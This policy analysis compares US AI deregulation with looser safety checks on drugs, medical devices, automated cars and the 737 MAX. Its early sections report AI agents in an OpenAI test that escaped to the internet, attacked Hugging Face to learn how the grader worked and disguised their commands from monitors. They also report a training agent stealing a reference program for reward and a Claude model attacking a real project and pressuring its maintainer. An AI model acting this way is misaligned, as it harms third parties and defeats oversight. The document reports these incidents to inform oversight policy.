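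Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments that could help the group. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and carried it out anyway.

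The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading software worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers to their tasks, but they wrongly believed that the software would check the record of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. Agents also disguised some of their own commands in about 7 percent of the records that the researchers evaluated, always on a small scale. A company that oversees agents by reading such records needs them to be accurate.

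The investigation had limits beyond the narrow scope that OpenAI set. The researchers spent six days at the company and had to rely on often-unreliable AI agents to read most of the material. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

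### The warnings OpenAI missed

By OpenAI's own account, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission around 26 May, weeks before the attack. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty decided that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the shared service had crashed, engineers discovered that agents had taken control of it. They took it offline and blocked the flaws they knew about, but the managers responsible did not realise how important the messages between agents were. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

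Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its own test until 20 July, and it told the public the next day.

OpenAI also found that it had sometimes trained its models to behave this way. In one training task, an agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into where OpenAI kept the original, copied it and received a reward for a correct answer. Such cheating became more common during the training before the break-in.

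The repeal of federal rules did not cause any of these mistakes. Biden's order would have required OpenAI to report certain plans and test results, but not to isolate its agents better or stop a test after an alert. The table compares what several existing, repealed and proposed duties might have achieved.

| Duty | Could it have prevented the attack? | Could it have detected it? | Would it have led to disclosure? |
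|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting rules (repealed) | Unlikely, since officials could not stop a test | No | Perhaps later and in confidence |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Only if OpenAI's own framework required better isolation | No | Not as an incident, according to the state |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Perhaps, through its security duties | No | Unclear, because the main model was never on the market |
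| Reports of escapes that cause no harm (proposed) | Perhaps, if officials had acted on the escape in May | No, since the company must notice first | Yes, to officials |
| Audits that cover internal use (proposed) | Perhaps, by finding the weak isolation | Perhaps, with continuous monitoring | Depends on what the auditor may publish |

Europe's law has a gap because it focuses on products. Developers must report serious incidents and protect their models, but only once a model is on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains. OpenAI might still have had to report GPT-5.6 Sol's role if it was already selling that model in Europe.

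Arnold and Llerena would close this gap by requiring companies to report a loss of control even when nobody is harmed, and by giving officials more information about models that companies use only internally. Whether a report arrived in time would depend heavily on the deadline. If the escape in late May had been reportable, California's 15-day limit would have required a report by around 10 June, a month before the attack. Under the same limit, a report about the 27 June alert would not have been due until 12 July, when the attack was already under way. New York's 72-hour limit, had it been in force, would have required that report by 30 June. Even with an early report, officials would have had to understand the danger quickly and persuade OpenAI to stop.

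Audits could have found the problem earlier. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors examine a company's internal use of AI, its security and its safety decisions, and conduct extra reviews after serious incidents. Most outside assessments now rely on public information, which would not have revealed that hundreds of agents shared one poorly protected service. But a yearly audit could easily have missed a message board that agents created in May.

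The most direct remedy was better monitoring by OpenAI. The company later ran its automatic review system on the incident's records and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. It also estimated that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Legally requiring developers to keep such monitoring on whenever they switch off other safeguards would probably have helped more than any of the reporting rules. It would also have taken little time, because monitoring does not delay a test.

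Nobody knows how often such failures happen. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to The Next Web. The disclosures may have clustered because escapes had become more common, or because OpenAI's announcement made it easier for other companies to admit to theirs. As KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out, silence from other developers does not mean their models have never escaped.

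### A failure in a government test

A government test went wrong in the same month. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute described testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and hacking safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

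When the institute then replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less in the institute's tests, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over to real work.

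American deregulation is a poor explanation for this failure because it happened in a British public body with no product to sell. Giving governments a larger role in testing may still be a good idea, but government testers need secure test environments as much as companies do.

### Restraint without a federal duty

AI companies also took safety measures that no federal rule required. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Google DeepMind extended its safety framework to cover manipulation and the internal use of models. After the break-in, OpenAI stopped all work on the research model responsible and let outsiders read more than a thousand unredacted records of its agents' reasoning and actions.

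Anthropic's six-week training delay of November 2026 went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that month, Dario Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Both steps could hurt a company with close rivals considerably, so we would not expect them if competition always defeated caution.

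Supporters of looser rules can reasonably cite this conduct as evidence that companies take precautions for their own reasons. Reputation is probably one of those reasons. Wan and colleagues noticed that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of their index, and suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from an excellent one. If so, concern about reputation prevents the worst secrecy but doesn't produce much openness.

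Customers may have more influence on what companies disclose. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to other businesses, averaged 78 points on the same index, while a group that included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic averaged 36. A bank buying an AI system can insist on seeing its documentation, but someone using a free chatbot cannot. However, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs do not build the most capable models and may differ from frontier developers in other ways.

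Fear of lawsuits could explain some of OpenAI's openness after the break-in. Fifteen states told the company to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general later sent it a subpoena, according to The Next Web. A company that expects to hand over its records in court loses less by publishing them first. OpenAI may also have had several motives for requesting a tougher law in California. An expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules could protect the company's lead by hindering competitors and help it reassure regulators and investors.

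If companies behave well partly because of state laws and lawsuits, their good behaviour is weak evidence that they don't need oversight. They might become less careful if Congress displaced the state laws. Biden's policy set no safety standard, so it might not have stopped companies from weakening their pause promises or prevented the summer's escapes.

The differences in transparency scores, the weaker promises and the fuller frameworks all correlate with changes in policy, but no published study isolates the effect of federal deregulation on any of them. New York's law may offer a better test from January 2027 because its reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, but the same few companies will have to obey both laws. California's first summary of incidents will also lack comparable figures from before 2025, since nobody was required to report them then.

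## What happened when other industries' safety checks were loosened?

Frontier AI has too short a history to show what happens after a government drops a safety check. Regulators of medicines, cars and aircraft have been relaxing or speeding up their checks for decades, and the results have been mixed. Faster drug reviews probably did more good than harm, and flying became safer after the government stopped controlling air fares. But two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after Boeing's own employees had done much of the work to certify the design.

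### Deadlines for reviewing drugs

Before selling a new drug in the United States, a company must persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications. The agency used the money to hire more reviewers, and in return accepted time targets for its decisions, typically six months for urgent drugs and ten or twelve for the rest. A drug is not approved automatically if the FDA misses a target, but the agency has to explain its delays to Congress when the fees come up for renewal.

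Reviews became much faster, and the FDA approved a larger share of the drugs it reviewed. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, an article for emergency physicians, puts that share at 60 percent in the early 1990s and 80 percent by 2000. The increase could mean that the FDA lowered its standards, that companies submitted better applications, or both.

In a 2008 study in the New England Journal of Medicine, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a review deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The odds that a company later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline. At those odds, if companies withdrew 2 percent of the other drugs, they would withdraw about 10 percent of these. The drugs approved just before a deadline were also more likely to receive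 a severe safety warning later.

Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA officials also disputed some of the data. In a 2012 paper in the American Journal of Political Science, Carpenter and three other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Their evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines cut short the final discussions. Difficult applications may also take more of the available time, so some of these drugs might have caused safety problems no matter when the FDA approved them.

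Patients also suffer when a good drug arrives late. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated that faster access under the 1992 law saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs took away at most about 56,000. They deliberately made the second figure high by attributing every safety withdrawal since 1992 to the law and assuming that nobody benefited from the withdrawn drugs. They published a later version as *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008).

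Philipson and colleagues calculated the life-years gained by estimating the economic value of having drugs sooner and converting it into years of life, not by counting patients who survived. In a later summary, Philipson and Sun put the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and the cost in safety at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. Dividing the dollar gain by the life-years gained values each year at $100,000, while dividing the highest safety cost by the 56,000 life-years lost values each at nearly $300,000. If each year gained were also valued at $300,000, the gain would shrink to between 60,000 and 103,000 years, and the low end would be barely above the number lost.

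The upper limit on harm also counts only drugs that companies withdrew, so it misses any injuries from drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings. Even so, the benefits probably exceeded the harm, and this is some of the best evidence that a faster safety check can leave the public better off.

The two sets of findings are compatible because extra reviewers can shorten a review without making it less careful, while a deadline can force a decision before reviewers have settled their doubts. The 1992 law added reviewers and set deadlines, and Philipson and colleagues measured the combined effect.

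### Medical AI

Most medical AI reaches American hospitals by an easier route than new drugs do. Under the FDA's 510(k) process, a company must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, usually without a new trial on patients. The older device may have reached the market the same way. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* warns that gaps in the evidence can therefore pass from one device to the next.

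Two groups of researchers have studied whether AI medical devices with less clinical evidence fail more often. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall records and found that 60 had been recalled. Devices whose makers reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and period of clearance. About 43 percent of recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

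The link looks weaker in a newer study. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices until August 2024. Companies recalled 7.8 percent of the devices that had no clinical performance study and 2.6 percent of those that had one. But devices that combine software with hardware had far more recalls than software alone, and adjusting for this and other differences removed most of the gap. For a typical device, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9 percent without a study and 3.7 percent with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely.

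A recall is also an imperfect sign of danger, because a faulty device is recalled only if someone notices the problem and acts on it. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. They suggest investors may push these companies to launch too early. Publicly traded companies may also sell more units, which would give users more chances to find a fault.

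On 6 January 2026 the FDA loosened its policy on some medical software. It will ease enforcement for certain programs that recommend a single diagnosis or treatment to a doctor, and will apply less scrutiny to wellness products that measure things like blood pressure (National Law Review, *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health*, 2026). Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026) reports that the agency kept its oversight of software that replaces a doctor's judgment or influences urgent care. The same day, the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software (Akin Gump, *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness*, 2026).

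FDA Commissioner Marty Makary said the changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The agency did not ask for public comments first, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size.

Nobody knows yet what the 2026 changes have done to patients. The data in both recall studies end in 2024, before the new policy. Future studies of the same kind may also miss the effect, because they start from the FDA's list of authorised AI devices, which will not include programs that no longer need authorisation.

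### Crash reports for automated cars

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving cars with either of two kinds of automation. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving under set conditions. A Level 2 system, such as those in most Teslas, steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road.

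Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced looser reporting rules in April 2025, saying the country was in "a race with China to out-innovate". The rules took effect on 16 June 2025.

| Crash | Reportable before | Reportable now |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag opens, or the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist | Yes | Yes, within five days |
| A robotaxi needs towing, with none of the above | Yes | Yes, within five days |
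| A Level 2 car needs towing, with none of the above | Yes | No |
| A robotaxi hits another vehicle or object and causes minor damage | Yes | Yes, monthly |
| Another vehicle hits a robotaxi and causes damage of $1,000 or less | Yes | No |

The third row attracted the most criticism. The Associated Press' *Tesla Could Benefit the Most From New NHTSA Rules* (2025) reported that Teslas accounted for more than 800 of the 1,040 crashes of partly automated cars that companies reported in the previous year. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive and then an adviser to Trump, had complained that the old rules made his company look bad. NHTSA replied that just 8 percent of cases were reported solely because of towing, although the towing column in its database was mostly blank.

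If the 8 percent figure is right, a group of cars with the same crashes in both years would produce 92 reports instead of 100. The number of reports can also rise because people drive more or carmakers learn about more of their crashes. A company whose cars send back detailed data may report more crashes than a rival that relies on customers to call. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* argued that the government should have strengthened the system instead of cutting it back.

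Even before the 2025 change, companies never had to report how far their cars drive. This is still the biggest gap, because nobody can calculate a crash rate from the federal data alone. Some commenters asked NHTSA to collect mileage, but the agency declined in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), explaining that the reports are an early warning of defects and are not meant for comparing companies. It does plan to make the reporting order a permanent regulation.

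NHTSA estimates that reporting now takes companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. Part of the drop comes from better estimates and more practice. The full difference equals the work of about six full-time employees across more than 100 companies, too few to have much effect on a race with China.

Some of the dropped reports had little value. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, found that the old rules had required reports of incidents as trivial as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. The new damage threshold is closer to the one for human drivers, which makes comparisons easier.

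*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed towing and 159 in which the other vehicle did, even though the automated car was usually the one that was hit. Fleet operators tow any car that cannot resume driving itself, however light the damage. The owner of an ordinary Tesla has less reason to have it towed if it still drives. NHTSA kept the towing rule for robotaxis, where towing is the weakest indicator of a crash's severity, and dropped it for Level 2 cars, where it is probably a better one.

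### Are driverless cars safer?

On the evidence so far, Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. For *Rise of the machines*, IIHS's study of crashes from 2021 to 2024, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read each crash report and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million miles without a driver. Human drivers in the same areas would have had about 200 over that distance. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, and its injury crash rate was 81 percent lower, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

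Waymo reports even better results over 271 million miles to June 2026, including 95 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. The company calculated these figures itself, but it did so from the federal crash reports and publishes the data so that others can check them.

The IIHS result has limits. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless cars did not use motorways during the study. The companies also write the crash descriptions. When Jang used a language model to determine from these descriptions which vehicle had hit the other, it identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which damage records showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. The result applies only to Waymo, because no other company publishes enough mileage data.

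Waymo's record supports both sides of the argument about oversight. If a rule had kept its cars off the road until they were perfect, more people would have been hurt driving themselves. But the reporting rule did not stop the cars from operating, and it supplied the evidence that they were safer than human drivers.

### Airline competition and the 737 MAX

Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which routes American airlines could fly and what they could charge. Congress began phasing out those controls that year and later closed the board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept its power to certify aircraft, license pilots and inspect maintenance.

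Alfred Kahn, an economist who had led the board and championed airline deregulation, later wrote that accident rates from 1979 to 1990 were 20 to 45 percent below their earlier averages, depending on the measure. Better aircraft and equipment were already making flying safer, so the drop should not be credited to deregulation, but deregulation clearly did not cause the disaster that critics had predicted. Many people had feared that airlines would respond to cheaper fares by spending less on safety, and the fear had some basis. The economist Nancy Rose found in 1990 that less profitable airlines, especially smaller ones, tended to have more accidents.

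Airline deregulation, which supporters of looser AI rules could cite as a success, ended government control of prices and routes but kept the safety checks. The United States never controlled the price of AI models or limited who could build them. The reporting duties that Trump revoked resemble the FAA's safety work much more than the Civil Aeronautics Board's control of prices and routes.

The FAA had long allowed some employees of aircraft manufacturers to approve technical work on its behalf. In 2005 it loosened this check by adopting a rule that let manufacturers select and manage these employees themselves, and Boeing began doing so in 2009. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

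In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, but important FAA officials did not know this. Investigators for a House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information, and that some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had not passed on problems they knew about. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they perceived potential undue pressure.

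After the first crash, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency then made its own serious mistake by letting the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

Delegation was not solely to blame. Boeing was rushing to compete with a new Airbus model, and its earlier aircraft had excellent safety records even though company employees had helped certify them. We cannot know whether the certification would have turned out differently if FAA engineers had done all the work. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf, but kept delegation because the agency does not have enough engineers to replace them.

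### What carries over to frontier models

The drug studies suggest that a deadline is safer when the reviewers have enough staff to meet it. Officials who still have doubts on day 29 of the 30-day federal review of a new AI model are in a similar position to an FDA reviewer near a deadline, but they can't refuse approval as the FDA can. They also have far less money than the FDA. In 2016 a drug company paid about $2.4 million for each application, so the federal testing centre's annual budget of $10 million equals the fees for about four drugs. If AI developers also paid for their reviews, the government could test models more thoroughly without taking longer.

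Boeing's case is a warning about the White House Accord, which lets AI companies choose their auditors and write the standards. Boeing had less freedom. The FAA set the standards, its representatives had legal duties to it, and it could take work back from Boeing at any time. The FAA still missed a dangerous change because it depended on Boeing to report changes. An AI auditor who sees only what the company chooses to share could miss a new capability for the same reason.

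The car data show how easily a government can lose its ability to measure danger. NHTSA dropped only some reports, and outsiders can still study the rest, but the federal AI testing centre has stopped publishing its safety reports altogether. If AI companies had to report incidents along with a measure of use, such as the hours their agents worked, researchers could at least tell whether failures were rising faster than use.

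### Where the comparison fails

Waymo could demonstrate its safety because its cars drove millions of similar miles. Frontier models are few, and each is different. If developers had released 30 comparable models without a catastrophe, the chance of one could still be as high as 10 percent per model, because at that rate 30 safe releases in a row would happen about 4 percent of the time. Such a record would be weak evidence of safety, and weaker still if the next model could do things that the previous 30 could not.

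These methods are also too slow for AI. Ren and colleagues found that half of medical AI device recalls came more than 15 months after approval. A frontier developer may release several new models in that time, so evidence about the first would arrive when few customers still used it. A government can ground an aircraft or recall a device after discovering a fault, but it cannot recover downloaded model weights.

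Some of these differences favour looser rules. An AI company can correct a faulty model on its own servers within hours, whereas Boeing needed 20 months to return the MAX to service in the United States. A chatbot that gives bad cooking advice does not need as much scrutiny as an airliner. A slow approval process designed for drugs could also leave people using an older model with more faults.

The size of the possible harm is the hardest thing to carry over from drugs to AI. Philipson and colleagues could put an upper limit on the damage from withdrawn drugs because a drug harms the people who take it, and researchers know roughly how many did. A model that helped someone start an epidemic would harm people who had never used it, and researchers have no earlier AI accident from which to estimate how many.
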